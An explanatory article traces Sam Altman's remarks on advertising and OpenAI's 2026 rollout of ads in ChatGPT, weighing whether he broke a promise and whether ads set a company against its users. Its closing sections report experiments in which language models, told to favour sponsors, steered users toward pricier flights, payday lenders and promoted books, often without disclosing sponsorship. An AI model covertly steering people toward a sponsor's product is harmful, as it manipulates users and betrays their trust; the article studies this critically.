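# How Sam Altman went from calling ads a last resort to putting them in ChatGPT

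## OpenAI, its ways of earning money, and the order of events

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. In May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and considered them a last resort for the company. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by late October it was selling them in 89 countries.

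Altman was born in 1985 and left Stanford after two years to co-found Loopt, a location-based social network for phones. He later joined and then ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. He has led OpenAI since 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now does its business through a for-profit arm. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

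ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. MIT's *President Sally Kornbluth and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss the future* (2024) describes it as the fastest-growing consumer software in history. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 1.2 billion people were using it each week in October 2026.

### Subscriptions, contracts and metered access

For its first three years ChatGPT carried no ads. Individuals could use it for free or pay a monthly subscription to get more than the free version offered. Companies and universities bought ChatGPT for their staff and students under contracts. Software developers paid to connect their own programs to OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface), for which OpenAI charges by the amount of text sent and returned. According to OpenAI's page about the Plus subscription, subscribers who also use the API get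 a separate bill for it. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists e-commerce as a source of income for OpenAI.

OpenAI kept these older businesses when it introduced ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, describes advertising as "one pillar" of the business alongside subscriptions, products for companies and the API.

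### How ads change who pays

A subscriber pays OpenAI the same amount whether they ask ten questions in a month or several hundred. An ad-supported service has a second customer, the advertiser, who pays to show messages to the user. The user pays less, or nothing, and the company's income depends on how many ads it shows, how many people click on them, or how many then buy something.

When the US test of ads in ChatGPT began, OpenAI charged $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared, or six cents a showing, and required each advertiser to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land, a trade site for online marketing. At that price, OpenAI would have had to show someone on the Free plan about 333 ads in a month to collect the $20 that a Plus subscriber pays. The comparison is rough, since a Plus subscriber can also use far more of the service, and the way advertisers pay has since changed.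 By the end of August, OpenAI reported, advertisers in most campaigns either paid by the click or had OpenAI's system aim for an outcome they wanted, such as a sale.

An affiliate fee is a commission that a seller pays when a user buys something they found through the service. The seller need not have paid for an ad. Altman has at times preferred this arrangement to advertising.

### Why a free question costs money

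OpenAI's costs rise with the number of questions people ask, because ChatGPT generates each reply afresh, whereas a newspaper's website can send a stored article to one more reader for almost nothing. The model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and specialised chips must run another round of calculations for each piece, so longer replies use more chip time and electricity. People on the Free plan pay nothing towards this, and message limits reduce the cost of serving them but do not remove it.

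Fortune, reporting the January announcement, described running the most advanced models as "brutally expensive". OpenAI gave a similar reason for the ads in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), saying that keeping the Free and Go plans fast and reliable takes a great deal of infrastructure, which ads help to fund. It is harder to establish how much the company spends on free users. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 computing costs at more than $9 billion, but that figure covers the whole company, and the article notes that OpenAI had not said how ChatGPT's users divide between free and paid plans.

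Subscribers cost money to serve too, and a very heavy user can cost more than the subscription brings in. But subscribers pay something each month, while the money to serve free users has to come from other customers, investors or advertisers.

### ChatGPT's plans and where the ads are

The table lists US prices as of October 2026. They come from CostBench's price-comparison page, *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, and the Pro prices also come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The last column is based on OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

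| Plan | Price per month | What it offers | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited messages, uploads and image generation | Yes |
| Go | $8 | More messages, uploads and images, and a longer memory | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | Higher limits and more advanced reasoning models | No |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | The most usage for an individual; the $500 plan adds a faster service | No |
| Business | $25 per user, or $20 on the cheaper billing option | ChatGPT for teams | No |
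| Enterprise | By quote | Added security, compliance and support for large organisations | No |

Edu, the plan for educational institutions, has no ads either.

Go subscribers may see ads even though they pay. Go is the newest plan for individuals. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the January announcement, traced the plan to a trial in India in August 2025, at ₹399 a month, or about $4.40. It had reached 171 countries by the time OpenAI launched it in the United States, on the same day it announced the ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Americans therefore could never buy Go without the prospect of ads, while Indian subscribers had it for about a year before ads arrived there.

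OpenAI has kept the division between plans that it set in January 2026, with ads in Free and Go and none in the rest. The January plan covered logged-in adults in the US, but by May advertisers there could also reach people using ChatGPT without logging in, as Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported. The first ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format with several pictures, which OpenAI is testing while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

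Free users can also now turn off ads without paying, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, including image generation. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported at the launch that Go users could do the same, but OpenAI now limits the option to the Free plan. A Go subscriber who wants no ads must therefore either switch to Free and accept the lower limits or upgrade to Plus, which costs two and a half times as much.

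OpenAI's current arrangement is more generous than its first pledge required. In January the company promised always to offer some way of avoiding ads, "including a paid tier that's ad-free". One such plan would be enough to keep that promise, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that this left OpenAI room to put ads in other paid plans. The company has not used that room so far. On its help page, it now promises always to offer ad-free paid plans, in the plural, as well as a free option with no ads and tighter limits.

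### The dates

- March 2024: Altman said on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and interviewer, that he disliked ads.
- 1 May 2024: Altman called ads a last resort at Harvard's Memorial Church, in a talk that Harvard Magazine (2024) covered.
- March 2025: Altman told Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, that he did not much like ads but would not rule them out; Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈OpenAI* (2026) is a later Chinese version of the interview.
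- June 2025: Altman said on OpenAI's own podcast that he was not totally against ads.
- 2 December 2025: Altman sent staff a "code red" directive that halted work on advertising, according to PPC Land.
- 16 January 2026: OpenAI announced that it would test ads on the Free and Go plans in the US.
- 9 February 2026: The US test began.
- 16–17 April 2026: Ads went live in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as The Keyword reported from OpenAI's release notes.
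- 11 August 2026: OpenAI confirmed that ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI said that ads would reach 31 more countries the following week, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).
- 19 August 2026: Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026) reported the start of ads in India, with more than 50 brands due to appear that week.
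- 5 October 2026: OpenAI introduced the visual format for image generation.
- 21 October 2026: OpenAI added 26 countries, for a total of 89, and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

The most recent figures are from October, and sources differ slightly on the number of countries with ChatGPT ads. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83. But it also gives 63 for September, and adding 26 makes 89, so OpenAI's own number is probably right. The same article reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to 100,000 less than two months later.

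Altman halted work on advertising in December 2025, so OpenAI must already have been doing some. The decision to build an ads business, or at least to prepare one, therefore came before the announcement, though it is not known how long before. The public dates show when Altman and OpenAI spoke, which may not be when they decided.

### What changed?

Putting ads in ChatGPT may have broken a promise, but that depends on what sort of statement Altman made in 2024. A promise would have bound OpenAI to stay out of advertising, at least while it had other ways to pay its costs. If he was only forecasting what the company would need, he could have been wrong without going back on his word. Some of what he said sounds more like taste, which wouldn't prevent a chief executive from approving ads. *For whose sake*, a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, quotes him saying at Harvard that he hated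 ads "just as a personal bias".

Or Altman's view may have stayed the same while OpenAI's circumstances changed, since calling ads a last resort leaves room to use them when the alternatives fall short. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called the January decision a major shift and linked it to OpenAI's wish for more varied income before a possible public offering. Altman's remarks alone can't show whether OpenAI had run out of better options, because that depends on the company's accounts.

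The answer matters beyond Altman's own consistency because OpenAI says its purpose is to benefit all of humanity. It argues that ads are part of this because they let more people use capable AI for little or no money. At Harvard, Altman objected to ads partly as a matter of taste, but he also said that they set a company's incentives against those of its users. Both claims could be true, in which case ads would bring ChatGPT to more people on terms that Altman had thought worse for them.

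## What Altman meant by a last resort in 2024

Altman discussed ads almost a year before he spoke at Harvard. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on 16 May 2023, Senator Cory Booker asked him whether OpenAI would ever run ads to earn a return for its investors. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He thought there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve for whom "there's no other model that works", but he said he really liked having subscriptions.

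A few minutes earlier, Senator Jon Ossoff had warned him about companies that design products to hold children's attention. Altman answered that OpenAI did not have an advertising-based business model and so was not trying to get people to use ChatGPT more and more. He said the company was so short of chips that it was better off when people used its products less. He was describing OpenAI in 2023 and did not say that it would stay that way.

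### The podcast, March 2024

Ads came up on Lex Fridman's podcast after a discussion of Google. Altman had described a page of Google results as "13 ads and then 10 blue links", and said he would rather find a better way to help people get information than build a copy of Google. He answered before Fridman had finished asking whether OpenAI had considered making money from ads. They discussed ads for about two and a half minutes, going by the timestamps in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

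"I kind of hate ads just as an aesthetic choice," Altman said. He thought the internet had needed ads to get going, but he called advertising "a momentary industry" and said the world was richer now. He seems to have meant that more people can afford to pay for online services directly. He liked people paying for ChatGPT and knowing that advertisers had not influenced its answers.

In the same reply he allowed that ads might work. He was sure there was "an ad unit that makes sense for LLMs", meaning an ad format for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He was also sure that a company could "participate in the transaction stream in an unbiased way", which sounds like an affiliate fee that has no effect on what ChatGPT recommends. But he worried about a future in which someone asks ChatGPT a question and it tells them to buy a certain product or go to a certain place on holiday.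 He said Twitter, Facebook and Google were great products, but that he didn't love using them because they were ad-supported, and he expected AI to make the problem worse.

Fridman said Wikipedia had made a bold choice not to run ads and had struggled to cover its costs as a result, and he asked whether OpenAI's approach was sustainable. Altman said the company still had to work out how to grow but would probably manage it. He thought it could have "a great business that pays for our compute needs without ads". ("Compute" means computing power.) When Fridman said he did not want to throw out ads completely, Altman replied, "I'm not saying that," and said he only had "a bias against them".

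### The talk at Harvard, 1 May 2024

About seven weeks later, Altman spoke to more than a thousand people in Memorial Church. His interviewer was Patrick Chung, a co-founder of the venture-capital firm Xfund and the first person to invest in Altman, as Josephy and Ravi reported in *'That's the Miracle'*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson. According to TechCrunch, Altman was asked whether OpenAI might use ads to give more people access to its products. Much of what he said makes more sense as an answer about using ads to pay for wider use.

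Altman began by disclosing a "personal bias" against ads, which he said he hated. He said they had been important in giving the early internet a business model, but that they put users' incentives at odds with the company's. Tubefilter, a trade site about online video, quotes this part of the answer in *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). Altman found ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling", partly because a user might not know who was influencing the chatbot's answers.

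Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*, from December 2024, quotes Altman telling an audience, "I'm not saying OpenAI would never consider ads," a remark that many later articles left out. He added that he did not like ads in general.

Altman's best-known line on the subject is "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us". He said he would run ads if they were "the only way to get everybody in the world access to great services", but would prefer another way if OpenAI could find one.

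Altman already had an alternative to ads in mind, in which richer people would keep paying for ChatGPT so that people who could not afford it could use it for free. He told the audience that OpenAI would do a lot more to improve the free version.

The plan depends on how many people pay and how much free users cost. About 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, according to figures from The Information cited in *Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads.' Now They're Coming to ChatGPT*, by the marketing-education company SmarterX. At that rate, each subscriber has to support 19 people who pay nothing. A $20 subscription divided among all 20 comes to $1 each per month, and the $20 must also cover the subscriber's own heavier use. This estimate leaves out the additional income from Pro subscriptions and business contracts, but it gives a rough idea of how much each subscription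 had to cover.

### Why some articles give the wrong date

Altman spoke at Harvard on 1 May 2024, according to Harvard Magazine, the HKS Student Policy Review (a publication at Harvard's school of government) and the description of Start Here's video *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*. The Crimson covered the talk in early May. Tubefilter dates it to October 2024, five months too late.

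The mistake probably comes from the video's late release. On 19 October 2024, Business Insider's *This is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's favorite question about AGI* described the interview as "just made public" and noted that it had taken place in May. Anyone who found the recording that autumn could easily have mistaken its release date for the date of the talk.

Other articles date the remark even later. MediaCat's *OpenAI and the allure of advertising*, which discusses comments that OpenAI's chief financial officer made in December 2024, says Altman spoke at Harvard "last month". The writer may have confused two interviews. *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) had reported in November on a conversation between Altman and Debora Spar, a senior associate dean at Harvard Business School, but that article is about AI and human values and doesn't mention ads. In January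 2026, Tom's Guide's *'People want to use a lot of AI'* placed the last-resort remark "just one year ago". eWeek's *OpenAI Rumor* also gets the occasion wrong, saying that Altman called ads a last resort on Fridman's podcast.

The correct date puts more than twenty months between the talk and the announcement of ads, rather than Tubefilter's "just over a year". That left Altman more time to change his mind, whether on his own or under pressure from OpenAI's costs.

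The date of Altman's talk also affects how the events of December 2024 look. That month the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was weighing up advertising, then added that it had "no active plans" for it. Altman's words were seven months old by then, so they are poor evidence of what he thought in December. But Abdullahi (2024) called his talk "recent" and set it beside Friar's comments in an article headed *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'*. A reader would think that the company's two most prominent executives were disagreeing in public in the same few weeks.

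### Did he promise not to run ads?

If Altman promised in 2024 to keep ads out of ChatGPT, OpenAI broke that promise when it began showing them on 9 February 2026. That would be true whatever the state of the company's finances.

His words do not support this reading. Three times in twelve months he had the chance to rule ads out, and each time he declined. He told Booker he would not say never, told Fridman he was not throwing ads out, and told the Harvard audience he was not saying OpenAI would never consider them. These qualifications were in his original answers, so he can't have added them later to excuse a change of plan. At Harvard he committed OpenAI to a better free version and talked about what the audience would see the company do, whereas on ads he talked about what he disliked and what he would prefer.

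Altman led people to expect that OpenAI would try other things before it turned to ads, which is a weaker commitment than never running them. But a chief executive can create expectations without promising anything. Some people might have chosen ChatGPT partly because they heard Altman say how much he liked its freedom from advertisers, and they could now feel misled, with some justification.

The idea that he had made a promise comes largely from how articles quoted him. SmarterX's headline pairs "Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads'" with the news that ads were coming, and its article calls his Harvard answer "unequivocal". The article quotes him on his personal bias against ads, on how unsettling he found the combination of ads and AI, and on ads as a last resort. It leaves out his remark that he was not saying never, which plainly makes "unequivocal" the wrong word.

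Search Engine Land's December 2024 article quoted Altman's podcast answer at length and included the qualification he made at Harvard. A later Search Engine Land article, summarizing his past statements, shortened the podcast answer with an ellipsis and ended the quotation just before he said he was sure that a suitable ad format existed. It also kept his Harvard remarks that ads were a last resort and that combining them with AI was unsettling, but left out the qualification. The quotations were close to his actual words, but the omissions made him appear to have no doubts about his objections to ads.

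*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, went further and combined Altman's remarks from the two occasions. It reports that he called the combination of ads and AI unsettling and hated "the idea" as an aesthetic choice. On the podcast, though, his aesthetic complaint was about ads in general, and in the same answer he mentioned a format that would suit chatbots.

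The Lowdown Blog's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT As Financial Pressure Becomes "Enormous"* (2026) called the announcement a reversal but noted that in 2024 Altman "did not completely rule out" ads.

### Ads at the bottom of a list

A last resort is an option someone is willing to use, but only after trying the others. If Altman used the phrase in this sense, he was ranking OpenAI's possible sources of income, with subscriptions and payments from developers at the top and ads at the bottom. Commissions on purchases probably fell in between, since he thought there was an acceptable way to take them.

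OpenAI would go against this ranking if it ran ads while one of the better options could still serve the same purpose. Altman stated that purpose both times he described when he might accept ads. At Harvard it was getting great services to everybody in the world, and in the Senate it was reaching people for whom no other model works. He did not mention keeping the company solvent, raising its profits or preparing it for the stock market. By his own account, then, ads would be consistent with the ranking if they paid for free use that subscriptions cannot support, but not if OpenAI added them mainly to broaden its income.

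It is less clear how strictly to take "the only way". Hardly any company could meet that condition literally, because it could always raise its prices, look for another investor or make do with a cheaper model. Altman was speaking off the cuff to students, so it seems fairer to ask whether the alternatives had fallen well short than whether they were all impossible.

OpenAI's and Altman's statements in January 2026 only partly fit the ranking. Altman wrote on X, as Tom's Guide reported, that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay". This is close to his old condition, although people who don't want to pay are a larger group than people who can't. The company's announcement, which Fortune quoted, described its subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong" and said it wanted "a diverse revenue model". A company that had run out of better options would probably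 not describe itself this way. The ads on the Go plan are also hard to explain as a last resort, since Go subscribers already pay. OpenAI could answer that the ads keep the price at $8, and that some of these subscribers would not pay more. Judging whether ads were a last resort therefore requires looking at OpenAI's finances.

### A matter of taste

Altman's wording also suggested that he was only reporting a dislike of ads. He spoke of an aesthetic choice and a bias on the podcast, and of a personal bias at Harvard. People who disclose a bias usually want others to make allowance for it.

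If Altman was only describing his own taste, nothing OpenAI has done since could contradict him. Only evidence about Altman himself, such as signs that he privately liked advertising in 2024, would show that he had misreported it.

Altman objected to ads partly as a matter of taste, but he also gave reasons. He said that people who pay for ChatGPT know that no advertiser has influenced the answers, and that ads pull a company's incentives away from those of its users. People who don't share his taste can still judge these claims. If the claims were true in 2024, neither his softer feelings about ads in 2025 nor OpenAI's need for money made them false.

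Of the three readings, the one that fits Altman's words best is that he was ranking ads last among his options. It explains why he repeatedly declined to rule ads out and why he named a condition under which he would accept them. His taste and his reasons explain why he ranked them last. He could have meant all of this at once, but a promise not to run ads would contradict what he said on each occasion.

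### The forecast that OpenAI could manage without ads

Altman gave Fridman a forecast about paying for computing, not a promise. He was somewhat cautious, adding that OpenAI still had to figure out how to grow. He also said only that the company *could* have a great business without ads. Adding ads later does not prove him wrong, because a company that can do without advertising income may still want it.

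The forecast would have failed if OpenAI's other income could not cover the computing it needed. That need has grown a great deal, and Altman has since put the company's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centres, according to Tubefilter. He might have correctly judged the costs he could foresee in March 2024 but not those OpenAI took on later. OpenAI chose some of those later costs, so they are harder to blame on bad luck.

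Altman is unlikely to have been right about both the forecast and the last resort. If OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads, as he predicted, it had a better option and did not need to resort to them. If it could not, his prediction was wrong, but turning to ads was consistent with what he said at Harvard.

He could avoid this only if OpenAI could have broken even without ads by giving free users less, for example by cutting their message limits or keeping the better models for subscribers. Fewer people could then have used good AI, so ads could still have been the only way to offer it to everybody, which was the condition he set at Harvard. Whether he kept to his ranking therefore depends on how much free use OpenAI could have afforded without ad revenue.

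## The argument that advertising sets a company against its users

Nobody needs to see OpenAI's accounts to judge the reasons Altman gave for disliking ads. At Harvard he said that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, in the words that Tubefilter quotes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he made the point about himself as a customer: because he paid for ChatGPT, "I know that I'm not the product". He never set the argument out in steps, but his remarks fit together as three premises and a conclusion:

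- A company serves whoever pays it.
- What advertisers want often differs from what is best for users.
- A chatbot gives one fluent answer, so users cannot see whose interest shaped it.
- Ads therefore do more harm in a chatbot than on a page of links.

Google's founders made much the same argument about search engines before Google had any ads. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper in which Brin and Page introduced Google, included an appendix headed "Advertising and Mixed Motives". They argued that ads often made search engines less useful and that companies funded by ads would tend to put advertisers first. Battelle (2007), in *For What It's Worth*, returned to the appendix as the number of ads in Google's results grew. A writer in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) recalled the argument after reading Altman's Harvard remarks.

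Google took in more than $260 billion from advertising in 2024 (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*). That doesn't show whether its founders' warning about advertising was right. People may have kept using Google because the ads did them little harm, or because any harm was hard for them to notice.

### Who a company serves

About 95% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid nothing in July 2025. Altman passed over this when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage that October. He said people trusted ChatGPT because "you're paying it, or hopefully, all are paying it", and because it was at least trying to give them the best answer, according to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. But someone on the Free plan who asked about hotels had as much reason as a subscriber to think the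 answer unbiased, because nobody was paying OpenAI to prefer one hotel to another.

Advertisers also need users, so OpenAI would lose advertisers as well as subscribers if people stopped trusting ChatGPT's answers. A hotel chain, for example, buys ads in ChatGPT only because people ask it about hotels. Altman relied on this reasoning in February 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, ran commercials suggesting that ads would corrupt what a chatbot tells people. "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that," he wrote on X, in a post that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted.

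The fear of losing users is a good reason to expect OpenAI to avoid obvious abuses. But users won't leave over a bias they don't notice, so that fear does little to prevent one. A company that urgently needs money might also accept some loss of trust later in return for income now.

Subscriptions can also set a company against its users. OpenAI earns most from people who pay for Plus and then hardly use it. It can also gain by encouraging heavy use, because someone who relies on ChatGPT every day is less likely to cancel and more likely to reach the limits of a $20 plan and move to one that costs $100 or more. A chatbot that flatters people, or ends every answer by offering to do something else, could help OpenAI keep subscribers without showing them ads. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, add that a company can tilt answers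 towards its own products even when no advertiser is paying.

Advertising gives OpenAI a customer who cares which hotel someone books, while a subscription gives it no reason to care. Advertising also makes long conversations more profitable, because each extra message is another chance to show an ad. An extra message from a Plus subscriber only adds to OpenAI's costs. Altman was right that ads create a conflict, but he made paying for ChatGPT sound like better protection than it is.

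### The hotel that pays for its place

Cowen told Altman that he had used GPT-5 to find almost all his hotels on a summer trip through France and Spain, and that OpenAI had earned nothing from it. Altman replied that if ChatGPT took payment to put a worse hotel above a better one, "that's probably catastrophic for your relationship with ChatGPT".

Suppose the sponsor's hotel is the second-best choice, pleasant but slightly noisier than the best one at the same price. A traveller who follows ChatGPT's advice still gets a decent room and may never hear of the better hotel. The sponsor gains a guest and OpenAI gets paid, while the traveller has a slightly worse stay. The catastrophe Altman warned of happens only if travellers find out, which is least likely when the sponsor's hotel is almost as good as the best one.

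The traveller loses nothing if the sponsor is the best hotel, but Altman seemed to doubt that this happens often. He told Cowen that ads on Google "are dependent on Google doing badly", because nobody would need to buy an ad above the results if the results gave the best answer.

This goes too far. The best hotel might buy the ad to keep a rival from appearing above it, and an excellent new hotel might have too few reviews to rank well. Search Engine Land reported that Altman has praised Instagram ads for showing him things he would not otherwise have found. Still, a hotel that ChatGPT already recommends has less to gain from an ad than one it doesn't recommend. How much a hotel will pay also depends on its profit from each booking, and a profitable hotel isn't necessarily a good one for the guest. So advertisers' interests often differ from users', but not always.

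Altman preferred a fee on bookings. ChatGPT would show the hotel it guessed was best, the user would book it with one click, and OpenAI would take "the same cut that it would take from any other hotel". He thought this was "probably okay" as long as nothing had influenced the choice.

If the fee never changes the ranking, the traveller has nothing to complain about. OpenAI's incentive to change the ranking depends on what "the same cut" means. At 10%, the company would earn $20 from a $200 room and $40 from a $400 room, so it would still gain by sending people to more expensive hotels. A fixed sum per booking would remove that incentive, but OpenAI would still earn nothing from a hotel outside the scheme or a traveller who stays with a friend.

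Cowen worried that people would find a hotel through ChatGPT and then book it through a cheaper service, which would force OpenAI's commission down to whatever the cheapest service charged. He said he was not worried about payola, meaning secret payment for favourable treatment. Altman agreed that margins would fall and said that hotel booking was "certainly not" the way to make money from the world's smartest model. If Cowen is right, the kind of fee that harms users least may earn little. Payment for a recommendation is harder to undercut, because the hotel benefits from it wherever the traveller books.

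### Models with a sponsor in their instructions

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to Altman's example. They had 23 language models act as travel-booking assistants and showed them two flights for the same trip. The sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as the other. The system prompt, instructions that the company running a chatbot writes and users do not normally see, encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that bias towards a particular airline would not distort the results. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

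Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers whose circumstances suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the booking company would earn. They then fitted this equation to the models' choices:

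log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's starting tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures its response to the customer's extra cost, and γ its response to the company's commission. Most models started with a moderate or strong tendency to recommend the sponsor. They generally responded to the customer's cost, but less consistently to the commission.

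*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53%.

The replication also found that the size of the commission hardly mattered. When GPT-3.5 Turbo advised a customer with $5,000, it recommended the sponsored flight 71% of the time whether the commission was 1% or 20%. The customer's wealth mattered far more. At a 1% commission, the rate rose from 15% for a customer with $500 to 93% for one with $200,000. The small effect of commission size offers users little reassurance, because the company that earns the commission also writes the model's instructions.

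Telling models to put the customer first had mixed results. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested became less likely to recommend the sponsor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it in more than 90% of trials even when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests. In the replication, a similar instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

Customers could get better recommendations by changing their prompts. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the customer's message asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models. The paper is named after the table, but the table may have added only a little, because a prompt that just asked for the cheapest flight at a suitable time brought the rates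 down to 2.4% and 6.5% respectively. Such prompts would help less with hotels, since few travellers simply want the cheapest.

The models did worst with users in financial trouble. Wu and colleagues tested how models advised such a user when the system prompt encouraged them to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, if this was "necessary for the user's benefit". GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders 71% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, but every other model tested in this setting did so in at least 60% of trials. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday loans in all 200 trials. That count included any reply with a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it could include warnings, though a check of 30 replies found little sign of this. Claude's result means that a model can act as an assistant and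 still refuse to promote a harmful sponsor.

The exact percentages for flights are uncertain. Maier and colleagues used other language models to classify the replies, and the rate for the same 1,000 replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model classified them. Wu and colleagues also give conflicting figures for some Claude and Gemini results. But even at the lowest of the three rates, nearly half the customers were advised to pay roughly double.

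### Whether users can see whose interest won

Wu and colleagues also had a customer ask to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and in 89% of those cases it did not disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements by any model about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking those details would not have revealed an undisclosed sponsorship to the customer.

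When a chatbot starts promoting products, its shopping advice could become less reliable without users noticing a general decline in its answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing models to include ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on some standard tests, so a chatbot with ads could still explain tax forms and fix code almost as well as before.

Some people had this worry before ChatGPT carried ads. In April 2025, Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people about ads in chatbot answers. Two found such ads acceptable and 31 found them unacceptable. People raised concerns about trust and objectivity in more than a third of the written comments. One participant wrote of hidden ads that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence". About a fifth worried that a chatbot would make false claims about the products. The survey is too small to show how common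 these views are, and people's reactions to an imagined ad may differ from how they behave when they see a real one.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so about 20% of readers would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

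| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
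| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The score in the last column is the share of books that were actually sponsored among those a person named as promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

When the chatbot tried to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, and few could say which books it had promoted. Labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. Labels may have had little effect because they show that a seller has paid but not how the chatbot is arguing for the book.

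The chatbot made much of that argument by playing down the alternatives. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Someone who checked only what it wrote about the sponsored book would miss this. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbot used.

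It is less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. Salvi and colleagues let each person keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. But the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so even a book picked at random was likely to be good. Being steered to one of these books is like being steered to a sponsored hotel that is almost as good as the best one. People might have minded more if they had been persuaded to pay double for a flight.

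The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Altman had predicted a catastrophic loss of trust if ChatGPT sold its recommendations. This change was much milder, but the participants had used the chatbot only once, while many people have relied on ChatGPT for years.

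The experiment also tests Altman's conclusion that ads do more harm in a chatbot than on a page of links. Moving sponsored books to the top had about the same effect in a chatbot as on a search page. The 4.4-point difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers sized the groups to detect differences of about ten points, so they could have missed a smaller one. The large increase came when the chatbot promoted books in its own words. The experiment therefore supports Altman's conclusion for ads that shape what a chatbot writes, but gives little support for extending it to every ad in a chatbot.

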